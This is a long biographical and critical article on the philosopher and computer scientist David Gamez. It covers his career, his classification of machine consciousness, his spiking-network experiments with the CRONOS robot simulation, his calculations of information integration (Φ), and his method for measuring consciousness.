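# David Gamez: career in philosophy, machine consciousness and the measurement of intelligence

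## Career, philosophical training and the field of machine consciousness

David Gamez is a philosopher and computer scientist who works on consciousness and intelligence in humans, animals and machines. He is a senior lecturer in computer science at Middlesex University in London and has doctorates in both philosophy and computing. Most of his research concerns phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, such as the red someone sees when looking at a tomato or the pain of a burn, as distinct from the words and movements that go with it. He has worked on a project to build a conscious robot and has proposed a general method for measuring and predicting consciousness. He is currently working on a single scale of intelligence for humans, animals and AI systems.

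### Career

Gamez went to Trinity College, Cambridge. The university's alumni notice of his book *Human and Machine Consciousness* (2018) lists him as "Trinity 1992", by Cambridge custom the year he entered. He then took a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Essex, from 1996 to 2001 according to a promotional biography, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. David Gamez*. There he applied the methods of Continental philosophy (roughly, the tradition from Hegel through Husserl and Heidegger to Derrida) to problems of self-reflection.

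According to Lifeboat's dates, the end of this doctorate overlapped with an MSc in information technology at Queen Mary, University of London (2000–01), where he wrote an editor and simulator for biologically structured neural networks. He stayed at Queen Mary as a researcher until 2006, working first on Safeguard, a project to protect critical infrastructure. The earliest publication listed in Middlesex University's *Dr David Gamez* is a 2003 paper, written with Bigham and Lu, on detecting anomalies in SCADA systems, the software that operators use to run electricity grids and similar networks.

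Gamez turned to consciousness in 2004, when he returned to Essex for a second doctorate, this time in computing, under Owen Holland. Holland's CRONOS project was an attempt to build a conscious robot, and Gamez later wrote that it "started my work on human and machine consciousness". His thesis was *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines* (2008). According to Lifeboat, he then wrote back-end web software for the newspaper group Trinity Mirror in 2008–09.

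He then moved to Imperial College London. According to the slides of his Whitehead Lecture at Goldsmiths, *Perception, Causation and the Scientific Study of Human and Machine Consciousness* (2010), he worked with Igor Aleksander in 2009–10 on a way of analysing neural networks for consciousness, and from 2010 with Murray Shanahan on simulators. He had already described both men's systems in his survey of the field, *Progress in Machine Consciousness* (2008).

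According to the speaker's note for the Headstrong Club's *Can We Build a Conscious Machine?*, Gamez held a Turing Fellowship at the Sackler Centre for Consciousness Science at the University of Sussex from 2012 to 2015. It was part of a research programme that the mathematician Barry Cooper ran for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, with funding from the John Templeton Foundation. Cooper (2011) offered five fellowships of £75,000 to researchers within ten years of a doctorate, and three smaller scholarships to people aged 25 or under. The eight places attracted 92 proposals, according to Cooper's announcement of the Turing Centenary Research Project (2012). Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at Sussex, supported Gamez's application. The grant gave Gamez time to write. Four of his papers and chapters on consciousness are dated 2014, and he credits the fellowship with making the 2018 book possible.

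According to Lifeboat, Gamez joined Middlesex University as an associate lecturer in 2015 and became a lecturer in 2016. The university records his promotion to senior lecturer on 1 September 2019. He leads a module on web applications and databases and supervises student projects on AI. He has published on brain-inspired cognitive systems with Christian Huyck and Y. Ji. He has also written short commentaries on the consciousness of fish and the intelligence of sheep, and a chapter on whether the digital copies of people in the television series *Black Mirror* could feel pain.

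### Two books of philosophy

Before publishing a book on his machine work, Gamez edited one philosophy book and wrote another. He edited the first, *What Philosophy Is* (Carel and Gamez, 2004), with the philosopher Havi Carel. The library record dates it to 2004 and a supplier's listing dates the hardback to 10 March 2004, so the 2003 date in an author note on a bookseller's page is almost certainly a mistake. Simon Blackburn wrote the foreword, and the contributors include Michael Friedman, Simon Critchley and Manuel DeLanda.

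The essays came from a seminar series titled "Philosophy As…", in which each speaker treated philosophy as something else, such as therapy, nomadism or a logo. Annie Wagner, who reviewed the book for The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, found many of the essays energetic and some of them silly. She was lukewarm about Gamez's closing essay, which defends the approach, and thought it narrow in scope and perhaps a little defensive.

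His first book as sole author, Gamez (2007), *What We Can Never Know*, looks for places where very general theories run into trouble because they apply to themselves. A theory of perception, for example, also covers the perceptions that served as evidence for it. Gamez calls this loop a circle and distinguishes three kinds. In a stable circle, the theory still holds when applied to itself. In a collapsing circle, the theory destroys the grounds for believing it. In an unstable circle, the theory comes out both true and untrue.

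His main example of a collapse is the theory that the brain produces experience. The 2010 lecture explains most clearly, step by step, how the argument begins. According to physics, the world contains wavelengths and molecules but no colours or smells, so these seem to come from the brain. Yet people experience colours in front of them, not inside their heads. The brain might project colour onto real objects, but only if the head a person experiences is in the same place as the physical head, and Gamez thinks it is not. Amputees feel phantom limbs so vividly that some try to step onto a missing foot. Dreamers have whole bodies and landscapes, and people who report out-of-body experiences describe looking down on themselves from the ceiling. He concludes that the experienced body and the experienced world belong to the same internal model, a kind of virtual reality entirely within the physical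 brain.

The theory rests on observations of brains, but it also implies that nobody has ever observed a real one. Every brain that a surgeon has touched or a student has dissected was an object in somebody's experience, and therefore virtual. David Braid's review, *What We Can Never Know by David Gamez* (2009), quotes a passage from the book in which the brain hypothesis then becomes "an absurd metaphysical and theological leap".

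The last step is doubtful because it assumes that only direct contact with a thing counts as evidence for it. A pilot landing in cloud cannot see the runway, but the instruments are still good evidence of where it is, because its position affects the readings. Gamez could answer that engineers once checked those instruments against runways they could see, whereas nobody has ever compared a virtual brain with a real one. That seems right, and it undercuts the belief that real brains look anything like the grey objects we see in jars. But it leaves open whether regularities in experience can support conclusions about a hidden cause. A more recent IAI essay, *"Reality is a controlled hallucination" is not incoherent*, discusses the same puzzle for the theory that the brain constructs experience by predicting its inputs. It considers giving up the idea that the brain constructs the world we live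 in, and treating predictive theories as idealised models that are not literally true of the mind. Its own solution is to drop the realist assumptions behind the puzzle.

Braid had reservations about two of the other chapters. In the one on time, Gamez draws on Bergson and Ouspensky to build an elaborate model of time as a film projector, then uses Kojève's reading of Hegel to argue that if we lived in objective time we could not speak about it. Braid, a composer who has researched musical time, found this part hard to follow and "probably the least convincing". In the chapter on madness, Gamez argues that psychiatric diagnosis follows the customs of a particular society, and ends by merging madness and reason into one zone. Braid objected that this theory defeats itself, because neither a mad person nor a sane one can know which they are. Gamez accepts this consequence and classes the theory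 as an unstable circle, a category for theories that are both true and untrue. Such a category may make it too easy to keep them. Braid liked how Gamez builds his case from first principles, and suspected that the book's real use might lie in everyday questions, such as what a culture counts as madness, rather than in the grand question of ultimate knowledge.

### From scepticism to correlates of consciousness

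In the 2010 lecture, Gamez remarked that anyone who accepts the virtual-reality picture "might want to stop believing in brains", but he spent the rest of the lecture on how to study them. He dealt with the difficulty by treating experience and the physical world as two sets of observations, suspending judgement about the true nature of either, and looking for systematic relations between them.

Such research looks for correlates of consciousness, which are features of a system that are present whenever a given conscious state is present. Gamez gives the example of someone looking at a red flower, whose experience might occur together with neurons in one region of the brain firing 40 times a second. To find out, an experimenter records the brain of an awake person, asks what the person is experiencing, varies the conditions and sees which features of the brain change along with the reports.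 The awake human brain is the standard case because everyone agrees that it is conscious. A robot cannot be used this way because whether it has any experience is the question under study.

The method cannot test whether consciousness depends on features of the brain that are always present and that no experimenter can remove from a living person. Haemoglobin is one of Gamez's examples, and a computer has none. Even a well-tested list of correlates would therefore leave some doubt about an artificial system that lacks these features.

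Much of Gamez's modelling uses spiking neural networks. A unit in these networks builds up input over time and sends a brief pulse to its neighbours when it reaches a threshold, roughly as a biological neuron does, whereas units in most artificial neural networks pass on a number. The timing of the pulses also carries information, and researchers can look in the simulation for the kinds of activity that neuroscientists have linked to consciousness in brains.

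### Four kinds of machine consciousness

When Gamez entered the field in 2004, "machine consciousness" could mean almost anything from a chatbot to a claim about robot pain. His 2008 survey, still the source of the vocabulary he uses, divides it into four:

- MC1: machines that behave outwardly as conscious beings do.
- MC2: machines with mental abilities that usually go along with consciousness, such as imagination or emotion.
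- MC3: machines with an architecture that someone has claimed to be a cause or correlate of human consciousness.
- MC4: machines that are phenomenally conscious.

The first category, MC1, needs some account of which behaviours go with consciousness, because people do many things unconsciously. Gamez borrows a case from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patient froze mid-sentence during a seizure, then drank from a cup of coffee but did not respond to any of Damasio's questions. Behaviour like this tends to be stereotyped. Gamez thinks humans can only hold a real conversation consciously, so anyone who tries to build a program that can pass the Turing Test is working on MC1. This applies however the program works, even if it is a giant lookup table.

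An experiment by Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow with a simulated Khepera, a small wheeled robot, is a good example of MC2. They evolved one network module to steer the robot around obstacles and a second to predict what its sensors would register next. Then they cut off the robot's sensor readings and fed it the predictions instead. It drove in much the same way as before, although the activity inside the network was very different. This is a simple form of imagination, and we can describe it as such without supposing that the robot experienced anything, just as, in Gamez's comparison, a computer can model the price of gold without containing any gold.

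MC3 covers work such as the neural simulation that Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues built in 1998 to test global workspace theory. On this theory, which comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars, many specialised processes run in parallel and compete to put their contents into a shared workspace, which broadcasts those contents to all the other processes. The simulated network performed the Stroop task, which involves naming the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. It could do easy versions with local processes alone but had to activate the workspace for the hard version. Dehaene's group wanted to understand brains and had little interest in whether their program was conscious.

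CyberChild, a simulated infant by Rodney Cotterill, is probably the closest thing in the survey to an attempt at MC4. It had a stomach, a bladder, pain receptors and a blood glucose level, and it "died" if the glucose ran out. Its survival depended on communicating its needs to a human operator. Cotterill modelled its nervous system on brain anatomy, with twenty units for each area, and hoped to find the correlates of consciousness and perhaps to produce consciousness itself. No system in the survey, CyberChild included, comes with good evidence of experience.

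The categories overlap. Stan Franklin's IDA was a program that assigned US Navy sailors to new posts. It conversed with them in natural language (MC1), had analogues of attention and emotion, including guilt over late orders (MC2), and used a global workspace (MC3). Franklin doubted that it was conscious but did not rule it out. Phenomenal consciousness (MC4) could also occur without the other three. If David Chalmers is right that even a thermostat may have simple experiences, phenomenal consciousness has little to do with what a machine can do.

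### Sorting the objections

The classification is most useful for assessing arguments against machine consciousness, because a critic may be attacking only one of the four types. In his Chinese Room argument, for example, John Searle imagines a person in a room who receives Chinese characters, follows a rulebook for manipulating them and passes out suitable replies without understanding a word. He concludes that running a program is never enough for a mind. Gamez observes that the room could still reproduce conscious behaviour (MC1), simulate imagination (MC2) or implement a workspace (MC3), so the argument applies only to MC4.

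He offers two replies in defence of MC4. First, a system might understand its symbols if they were connected to images, sounds and other sensory data. Second, brains and computers are both physical things made of the same particles. Searle accepts that the physical brain causes consciousness, so the question is whether brains and computers differ in a way that is relevant to consciousness, and nobody can answer that until someone explains how brains cause consciousness.

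The second reply is better than the first. Searle's argument concerns understanding, and elsewhere in the survey Gamez allows that a robot with grounded symbols might understand without experiencing anything. If so, grounding could fully answer Searle's argument and still leave the question of MC4 open. The Chinese Room therefore fits MC4 a little less neatly than the scheme suggests.

Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms apply mainly to MC1. Dreyfus argued that programmers could never capture human intelligence in a long list of facts and rules, because it depends on skills, a body, emotions and imagination. This is a problem for anyone who wants a machine to behave like a person in the real world, but it hardly affects a simulation of one brain architecture. Gamez points out that people working on MC2 and MC3 were trying to supply just the things that Dreyfus found missing. In 2008 Gamez expected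 no more from MC1 in the short term than chatbots that could hold simple conversations by telephone or on the web. Language models have gone far beyond that. This gives new weight to Stevan Harnad's argument, which Gamez reports, that once machines reproduce most human behaviour we will have to credit them with experience, since behaviour is the only guide we have. Large language models are still some way from Harnad's case, which concerned robots, but MC1 is now harder to separate from MC4.

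Roger Penrose makes a broader objection, that consciousness depends on physical processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, a conventional computer cannot achieve any of the four. Gamez finds the theory unconvincing, and adds that even Penrose does not rule out a conscious device that uses those physical processes.

That leaves what Chalmers calls the hard problem, which is to explain why there is any experience at all, over and above abilities such as discriminating, reporting and paying attention. It affects only MC4. Gamez gives several reasons why it need not stop the work. One is that consciousness might emerge in a machine, for example in a detailed simulation of a developing infant, without anyone knowing why. Even if it did, the builders would have no way to tell that they had succeeded, and Gamez says that nobody can develop conscious systems without methods for measuring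 their experience. He calls the search for such methods synthetic phenomenology, and his own contributions to the field began there.

The ethical worries also differ across the four categories. Thomas Metzinger has compared research on conscious machines to breeding cognitively impaired infants for experiments, since the early versions would probably be confused and in pain. This comparison applies to MC1, MC2 and MC3 machines only if they also happen to be conscious. Gamez concluded that researchers may want to keep the first three categories and deliberately avoid MC4, which again requires a way to estimate how likely a given machine is to have experiences. He was much less worried about machines taking over, and thought there might be hundreds of years to consider it.

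### Editorial work and the 2019 symposium

Gamez is an executive editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*, according to his Middlesex University staff profile. The journal published two of his papers on intelligence, in 2020 and 2021.

In March 2019 he co-chaired Towards Conscious AI Systems, a three-day symposium at Stanford in the spring series of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The other chairs were Antonio Chella of the University of Palermo, Patrick Lincoln of the research institute SRI International, Riccardo Manzotti of IULM University in Milan and Jonathan Pfautz of DARPA, the US defence research agency. The five also edited the proceedings, *Papers of the 2019 Towards Conscious AI Systems Symposium* (Chella, Gamez and colleagues, 2018), which came out three months before the meeting.

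Chella and Gamez wrote the account of the symposium in Baldini, Barrett and colleagues (2019), *Reports of the AAAI 2019 Spring Symposium Series*. They present it as a successor to a 2007 AAAI symposium, in a field that still had no regular conference. Gamez presented his classification, which ranges from machines that merely behave like conscious systems to machines that are phenomenally conscious. Chella described a robot with inner speech, Minoru Asada discussed artificial pain as a basis for empathy in robots, and Henry Shevlin spoke on the evolutionary relationship between general intelligence and consciousness. The liveliest debate was about ethics. In the plenary discussion, participants complained mainly that a lack of serious funding had slowed progress. They attributed the lack of funding partly to cultural attitudes in some countries and partly to the fact that few people could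 see how to make money from a conscious machine.

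## Neural networks built and analysed for consciousness

### The CRONOS project

CRONOS, the project that brought Gamez into the field, was one of the few large projects with explicit funding for machine consciousness. Its name stood for "Conscious Robot (Or Near Offer) System", according to the successor project ECCEROBOT. The EPSRC, a British research council, funded it through its Adventure Fund for high-risk work. According to Innovations Report's *Ground-breaking research to develop ‘conscious’ robot*, the grant was £493,290 and the fund backed only 13 of almost 700 applications. Holland ran the project from Essex, and Tom Troscianko, an expert on primate vision, led a team at Bristol that worked on parts of the robot's "brain". Holland said in CORDIS's *Scientists aim to develop conscious robot* that he hoped to learn about the nature of consciousness by building physical systems with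 an artificial form of it.

Holland, Rob Knight and Richard Newcombe made the robots. Knight built CRONOS itself in 2005, and it is now in the Science Museum Group's collection, listed as *CRONOS/ECCE1, the first anthropomimetic robot*. Its life-size copy of the human skeleton is made of a plastic that softens at 60°C, so the builders could shape it by hand. Its muscles are motors that wind in elastic cord. If someone pushes the arm down, the elbow flexes, the shoulder moves and the spine twists. The robot's own movements spread through its body in the same way, so a controller has to predict their effects and compensate in advance. This need for prediction was part of the robot's appeal, because some theorists think that such predictive models underpin consciousness.

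SIMNOS is a physics simulation of CRONOS with 41 virtual muscles. Newcombe also devised the code that converted its sensor readings into spikes and spikes into muscle lengths. Gamez contributed the neural network, the software that ran it and the analysis for consciousness, which together make up his 2008 thesis. The software interface for CRONOS was late, so in the thesis the network controlled only SIMNOS.

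Gamez wrote his own simulator because the existing ones were hard to connect to a robot and some had no graphical interface. *SpikeStream* (Gamez, 2007), presented at a neural networks conference, describes the simulator. It handles up to 100,000 spiking neurons and saves time by updating a neuron only when a spike reaches it. On a standard test network of 4,000 neurons, it needed at least 14 seconds to simulate one second of activity, while another simulator, NEST, needed one second.

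### A network that controls an eye

The network has 17,544 neurons and 698,625 connections. Its task was to turn SIMNOS's single eye towards a red cube and away from a blue one. SIMNOS's head and body were locked, and the eye could see only one cube at a time. Gamez designed the network around five mechanisms that Igor Aleksander considers necessary for consciousness: depiction (representing a world "out there" by combining sensory and motor information), imagination, attention, volition and emotion.

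A layer of 400 neurons, which Gamez named Motor Cortex, generates the eye's movements. Its neurons excite their neighbours and inhibit more distant ones, so only a cluster of two to four stays active, and random noise occasionally shifts the cluster. The cluster drives one or two of the 25 neurons in a layer called Motor Integration. Each of the 25 represents one combination of pan and tilt, and the eye moves to that position.

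During training, a copy of the motor signal also travels to two "sensorimotor" layers of 4,096 neurons each, one for red visual input and one for blue. The copy is delayed by 11 time steps (each a millisecond of simulated time) so that it arrives with the picture that the movement has produced. A learning rule strengthens the motor signal's connections to the sensorimotor neurons that are firing and weakens its connections to the others. After 50,000 steps, the motor signal alone makes these layers fire in roughly the pattern that the movement would bring into view.

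Two layers of 25 neurons, Emotion and Inhibition, switch the network between looking and "imagining". Red input excites Emotion, which keeps itself active and silences Inhibition. Blue input shuts Emotion down, so Inhibition becomes active and blocks both the visual input and the output to the eye. Motor Cortex keeps generating movements, but the eye stays still and the sensorimotor layers fire only in the patterns they have learned. As soon as one of those patterns represents red, Emotion becomes active again, the block lifts and the eye makes the movement.

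In one recording, the blue cube came into view at step 13,503 and the network went offline shortly after step 13,520. It "imagined" something blue at step 13,745 and something red at step 13,945. By step 13,966 the eye was looking at red. Other searches took more than 5,000 steps because the network tries movements at random.

Gamez tested the "imagination" by cutting the sensorimotor layers off from the visual input and comparing their activity with what the eye was seeing. He judged the match visually, without a score. The patterns were reasonably close, but the imagined patches were often too large, and several sometimes appeared at once. Some patches appeared when the cube was just out of view.

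For the behaviour test, he ran the untrained network for 100,000 steps with Emotion and Inhibition disabled, then trained the network, reconnected both parts and measured again. He did this five times, resetting the scene each time. Far fewer of the blue-sensitive input neurons fired when the full circuit was running.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the network blocks its visual input whenever it goes offline. Blue activity would fall even if the eye stayed on the blue cube and the "imagination" never found anything better. Measuring how long the eye pointed at each cube would have been more direct. Gamez notes that the eye keeps pointing at the blue cube during a search, which would be dangerous if the stimulus could burn a retina. He also admits that a simple reflex that turned the eye away from blue in a random direction might have worked as well. He expects imagination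 to be useful only when there are many blue objects and a random movement would probably land on another one.

### Correlates that no experiment can test

Before analysing the network, Gamez had to decide which features of the brain could serve as evidence of consciousness. Even if experimenters could remove a feature such as haemoglobin, they might not learn whether consciousness depends on it. If doctors replaced a patient's blood with a synthetic substitute and the patient behaved as before, the doctors could not tell whether the patient's experience had survived, because behaviour is their only evidence of it.

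Gamez makes the point with a thought experiment about a brain chip. One patient in the neurological literature lost the ability to see motion after damage to a particular area of cortex, and tea pouring into a cup looked frozen to her. In the thought experiment, surgeons replace this area in a healthy person with a chip that does exactly the same job. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person still describes moving objects correctly. Nor could the person discover through introspection that the experience of motion had gone, because they could then remember the loss and mention it later, which would mean that the chip had changed the functions of the brain.

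Gamez classes features such as the brain's material, size and temperature as type I correlates. Experimenters can change them without changing behaviour, so no experiment can show whether they matter to consciousness. He also counts the abilities to remember and report an experience as type I, since an experimenter who removes both can no longer measure the experience. Type II correlates, such as activity in a particular brain area, affect what people report, so experiments can test them.

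David Chalmers objects that if the chip could remove experience and leave the reports intact, what we say about our experiences would have very little to do with having them. Gamez replies that people can be badly wrong about their own experience, as in Anton's syndrome, where blind patients insist that they can see. The comparison is imperfect, because we know these patients are wrong from their failure at visual tasks, and the person with the chip would pass every one. Still, Gamez only needs to show that sincere reports can be mistaken, and Anton's syndrome is enough to show that.

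I find the distinction convincing, but its boundary is less clear than the thesis needs. Gamez says some forms of integration between brain areas might be type I, because a visual area cut off from the rest of the brain cannot contribute to any report. Yet he classes Giulio Tononi's theory, which identifies consciousness with integration, as a testable type II theory.

### A scale for the features that experiments cannot test

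Because no experiment can settle whether type I features matter, Gamez modelled what people would probably say about them. His ordinal machine consciousness (OMC) scale ranks systems by how closely they resemble a human brain in features such as speed, size and construction. He gives each feature a weight from 1.0 (the same as the brain) down to 0.1 and multiplies the weights together.

Gamez applies this method to his own network, which is about the right size (1.0) and has a biologically inspired arrangement of neurons (1.0). It runs much more slowly than a brain (0.55), its neurons are computer code (0.1), its two processors have to take turns simulating them (0.55), and it is digital (0.1). The product of these factors is about 0.003, which Gamez multiplies by another 0.1 because nothing in the simulation corresponds to molecules and atoms. The result puts the network at position 111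 of the 192 on the scale, for a rating of 1 − 110/192, or 0.43. A system that uses living neurons to control a simulated animal scores 0.99.

The scale assumes that a system already behaves like something we agree is conscious, such as a human being. An eye that avoids a blue cube falls far short of this, so the network's rating of 0.43 describes how people might judge a far more capable machine built in the same way. It does not mean that the network is 43% conscious or has a 43% chance of being conscious. Gamez chose the weights himself, called the choice "somewhat arbitrary", and had no survey data to check them against.

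### What the neurons represent

The next step was to find out which parts of the network carry information about the world. Gamez treated the firing of a single neuron as a mental state. He made a random 20% of the neurons in one layer fire at each time step, recorded the network for about 10,000 steps, and calculated how much the firing of each neuron in that layer revealed about the firing of each neuron elsewhere. The standard measure of this is mutual information:

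I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

Here x and y are each 1 if the corresponding neuron fires and 0 if it does not. The result is zero if the two neurons are independent and 0.72 bits, at this level of noise, if they always fire together. Gamez repeated the calculation for different delays to detect signals that take several steps to arrive.

Noise in the visual input produced values close to the maximum in the two sensorimotor layers. Noise in Motor Integration produced a peak in the same layers 12 steps later, as expected from the 11-step delay in the wiring plus one step to process the spike. These layers therefore respond both to what the eye sees and to where it points.

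The Emotion layer shared no information above the threshold with the visual input, which is odd for a layer meant to respond to red and blue. Gamez thinks its internal connections made it largely independent of its input. The result may also be partly due to his method, which compared neurons only in pairs. Emotion responds to the combined activity of thousands of neurons, so the activity of any one of them gives very little information about it.

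### Calculating Φ

Tononi's measure of information integration, Φ, is meant to show how far a system works as a whole. Gamez used the version that Tononi and Olaf Sporns published in 2003. The calculation starts with a group of neurons and divides it into two parts, A and B. It then replaces the activity of A with random noise, so that A is as unpredictable as possible, and measures how much of this variety reaches B:

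EI(A→B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(AB)

H is entropy, a measure of how varied the activity is. The same calculation in the other direction gives EI(B→A), and the sum of the two is the effective information across that division.

A group might be strongly connected across one division and barely connected across another, so the procedure must try every division to find the weakest, after adjusting for the sizes of the parts. The effective information across this weakest division is the group's Φ. A group is a "complex" if its Φ is above zero and no larger group containing it has a higher Φ. The complex with the highest Φ is the main complex, which is the conscious part of the system according to Tononi's theory.

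Gamez estimated the entropies from the connection weights, using a simplified linear model of how noise would spread, and did not use the network's actual spikes. His Φ values therefore describe the wiring and would be the same whatever the network was doing.

The procedure requires an enormous amount of computation because it has to cover every division of every group. Each neuron can be in A, in B or outside the group, so adding one neuron roughly triples the work. Tononi and Sporns said that a complete search was practical for up to about two dozen elements. Gamez extrapolated a running time of around 10^9000 years for 17,544 neurons.

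He therefore took shortcuts. The main one, which he developed with Newcombe, starts from a single "seed" neuron and adds connected neurons, keeping them only if they raise Φ. When no further addition raises Φ, the group is probably a complex. On Tononi and Sporns's eight-element examples, this method found all the complexes that mattered for his purposes, along with a few false ones. For the full network, he also tested only a sample of the possible divisions and stopped expanding groups that grew too large. Analysing the 25 neurons of Inhibition still took three and a half days.

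The main complex he reported has 91 neurons and a Φ of 103. It contains all of the Inhibition layer, most of the Emotion layer and a few neurons from other layers. This result is uncertain. Testing only some of the divisions of a group can miss the weakest one, which usually makes Φ too high. Also, some groups that included Inhibition reached a Φ of 129 before the program discarded them for reaching the size limit. If that figure is right, by Tononi and Sporns's definition there must be a complex with a Φ of at least 129, and the 91 neurons are not the main complex.

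Gamez published a journal paper on these predictions in 2010, *Information integration based predictions about the conscious states of a spiking neural network*.

### Three theories and three answers

Gamez then applied three theories to a recording of about 900 time steps, which included the episode with the blue cube. For each theory he needed a rule that a program could apply to every firing neuron.

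| Theory | A firing neuron is conscious if | Conscious during the recording | How the network chooses and makes a movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tononi | it belongs to the main complex | Neurons in Emotion and Inhibition | Unconsciously throughout |
| Aleksander | it shares information with both vision and eye position | Active neurons in the sensorimotor layers | Chooses unconsciously, moves consciously |
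| Metzinger | its highest-Φ complex includes a layer with feedback connections | Almost every active neuron | Plans and moves consciously |

Gamez concludes that, on Tononi's theory, the network had conscious states but was not conscious of anything, because the neurons the theory picks out did not represent anything according to the mutual information test. Tononi might not accept this, because he thinks the character of an experience depends on relationships within the complex. On Aleksander's theory, the network experienced patches of red, and occasionally an imagined patch of blue, but could not tell imagining from seeing.

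The theories disagree partly because they use different criteria. A neuron in the red sensorimotor layer can carry plenty of information about the cubes while lying outside the main complex, and highly integrated neurons deep inside Inhibition can carry none. Some of the disagreement also comes from the rules that Gamez wrote, since only Tononi's theory came with an algorithm. Thomas Metzinger's theory has eleven constraints, mostly in abstract language. Gamez used the three that Metzinger considers enough for minimal consciousness, then dropped one, transparency (roughly, that we do not experience our representations as representations), because nobody knows how to measure it. He notes that if the rule had also required neurons to be active offline, the visual input and motor output layers would no longer count as conscious.

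Gamez recorded the predictions in XML, a markup language, with one file for each time step. He argues that ordinary words would have been misleading, since a machine that responds to yellow light may experience nothing like our yellow. The files list each firing neuron, what it responds to and what each theory implies about it. He admits that they are almost impossible to read, and suggests that virtual reality could one day display them as a "debugger" for conscious states.

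The analysis could not provide an amount of consciousness. Gamez wanted to be able to say that the network had, for example, 5% of the consciousness of a waking person. But nobody had measured the Φ of a waking human brain, so he had nothing to compare the Φ value of 103 with. Nobody knew how much mutual information a neuron needs to count as depicting the world, either. Even measuring the brain's Φ might not have been enough. Gamez cites Anil Seth and colleagues, who showed that simple networks can have arbitrarily high Φ and that the value can depend on the observer's choice of units.

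The thesis nevertheless makes a "reasonable claim" to have given SIMNOS an extremely limited form of consciousness, on the grounds that three theories predict it. That claim is too strong, because the theories identify different neurons, the network was designed to satisfy one of them, and it cannot report anything that would be evidence for or against any of them. Gamez did show that a theory of consciousness can be turned into definite predictions about a particular machine, which makes it much easier to see where the theories conflict.

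### Training, connections and information

Tononi's group has redefined Φ more than once since 2003. In the 2008 version, by David Balduzzi and Tononi, the value depends on a system's state as well as its wiring, so Gamez's figure of 103 cannot be compared with later figures.

In *Iconic Training and Effective Information* (2009), Aleksander and Gamez used part of the 2008 version to study how training and connections affect the information a network generates. By this measure, a state is informative if it rules out many of the states the system could have started from. They built a network of 9,604 simple neurons, arranged as a square picture, and trained it to settle into one of four faces: Einstein, Mandela, Obama or Sarkozy. Each neuron looks up its inputs in a table of stored patterns and outputs the matching value.

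With 32 random connections per neuron, the network always ended in one of the faces. It has 2^9604 possible starting states, and the experiment did not measure how many lead to each face. If a quarter lead to each, arriving at Einstein reduces the uncertainty about the starting state from 9,604 bits to 9,602, and so generates 2 bits of information. With only six connections per neuron, Einstein and Mandela merged into a single blurred state, which generates 1 bit under the same assumption.

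When each neuron was connected only to a five-by-five patch of its neighbours, the network settled from a random start into patchworks of the four faces, and 30 trials produced 30 different ones. Because fewer starting states lead to any particular patchwork, each one generates more than 2 bits of information. By this measure, a useless patchwork is more informative than a clear picture of Einstein. Aleksander and Gamez see this as a reason to be careful about treating integration as a measure of consciousness, and Gamez later argued against information as a correlate of consciousness altogether.

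### Simulators, a game character and cell assemblies

Gamez then worked with Murray Shanahan, Andreas Fidjeland and E. Lazdins on tools for simulating spiking networks in real time and connecting them to bodies. They aimed to use graphics processors, which carry out many calculations at once, and published three tools in 2013. Version 0.2 of SpikeStream runs its networks on one such simulator, NeMo, and uses the iSpike library to exchange spikes with external devices such as the humanoid robot iCub.

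Gamez also worked with Zafeirios Fountas and Fidjeland on a computer game character, which they presented at a conference in Seoul in 2011. A global workspace of simulated neurons controlled the character, and they aimed to make it behave like a human player. A game is a richer setting than two cubes and allows direct comparison with people.

At Middlesex, Gamez returned to brain-inspired networks with Y. Ji and Christian Huyck. Their work uses cell assemblies, groups of neurons connected strongly enough that activity in some can spread to the rest and persist after the input stops. Their 2018 paper describes a system intended to mimic the dynamics of human thought. A 2023 conference paper applies cell assemblies to associative memory, in which one item brings another to mind.

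## A method for measuring and predicting consciousness

In Gamez's analysis of the eye-moving network, three theories of consciousness gave three different answers, and he had no way to choose between them. He needed a procedure for testing a theory on people before applying it to a machine, and he worked one out during his Sussex fellowship. *The measurement of consciousness* (Gamez, 2014) set out the basic assumptions, and his 2018 book *Human and Machine Consciousness* developed them into a full method.

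### The bubble of experience

Gamez defines consciousness as a bubble of experience, which contains colours, sounds and smells arranged in space around a person's body and perceived from one point of view. The bubble is "online" when it changes with the surroundings and "offline" in dreams, memories and imagination. He thinks the modern concept of consciousness dates from the seventeenth century, when physicists began to exclude colour, sound and smell from the physical world and people needed somewhere else to put them. Lecture slides by Gamez (2019), in *Understanding and Modelling Consciousness*, define consciousness as everything non-physical in our naive encounters with the world.

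That definition is less neutral than the method it introduces. Gamez promises in the book to suspend judgement on whether experience is physical, but he defines it as non-physical from the start, and anyone who thinks it is physical will object.

Gamez then turns to the hard problem. People usually approach it by picturing a grey brain and the colour red, then trying to see how one could produce the other. He thinks this is bound to fail because imagination can only recombine things that have already appeared in someone's experience, and the physical brain, as he had argued in *What We Can Never Know*, has never appeared in anyone's. Someone who attempts the exercise is comparing an experience of a grey lump with an experience of red.

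People find that comparison difficult too, but Gamez attributes this to lack of practice. He imagines a man who watches his own brain activity on a screen while holding an ice cube. Once the man has memorised the pattern, seeing it brings the cold to mind. Beyond such learned associations, there may be only brute regularities, in which a certain brain state goes with a certain experience for no further reason. Physics also has brute regularities among its most basic particles.

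This is a good diagnosis of the grey-brain exercise, but Chalmers's version of the problem doesn't depend on mental pictures. Nobody can picture a ten-dimensional superstring, yet physicists can work out what follows from the equations. By contrast, nothing about experience seems to follow from a description of the brain, and positing brute regularities leaves that gap open. Chalmers also proposes basic laws that connect the physical world with experience, so his view is closer to the book's than its mockery of armchair philosophers suggests.

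### What experimenters have to assume

Experimenters cannot observe another person's experience, so they rely on first-person reports, or c-reports. These include speech, button presses, bets on an answer and even a failure to respond. But such reports are easy to produce. Gamez gives an example of thirteen lines of code that output "Yes" in response to the question "Are you conscious?" and also output the statement that the program is a kitten.

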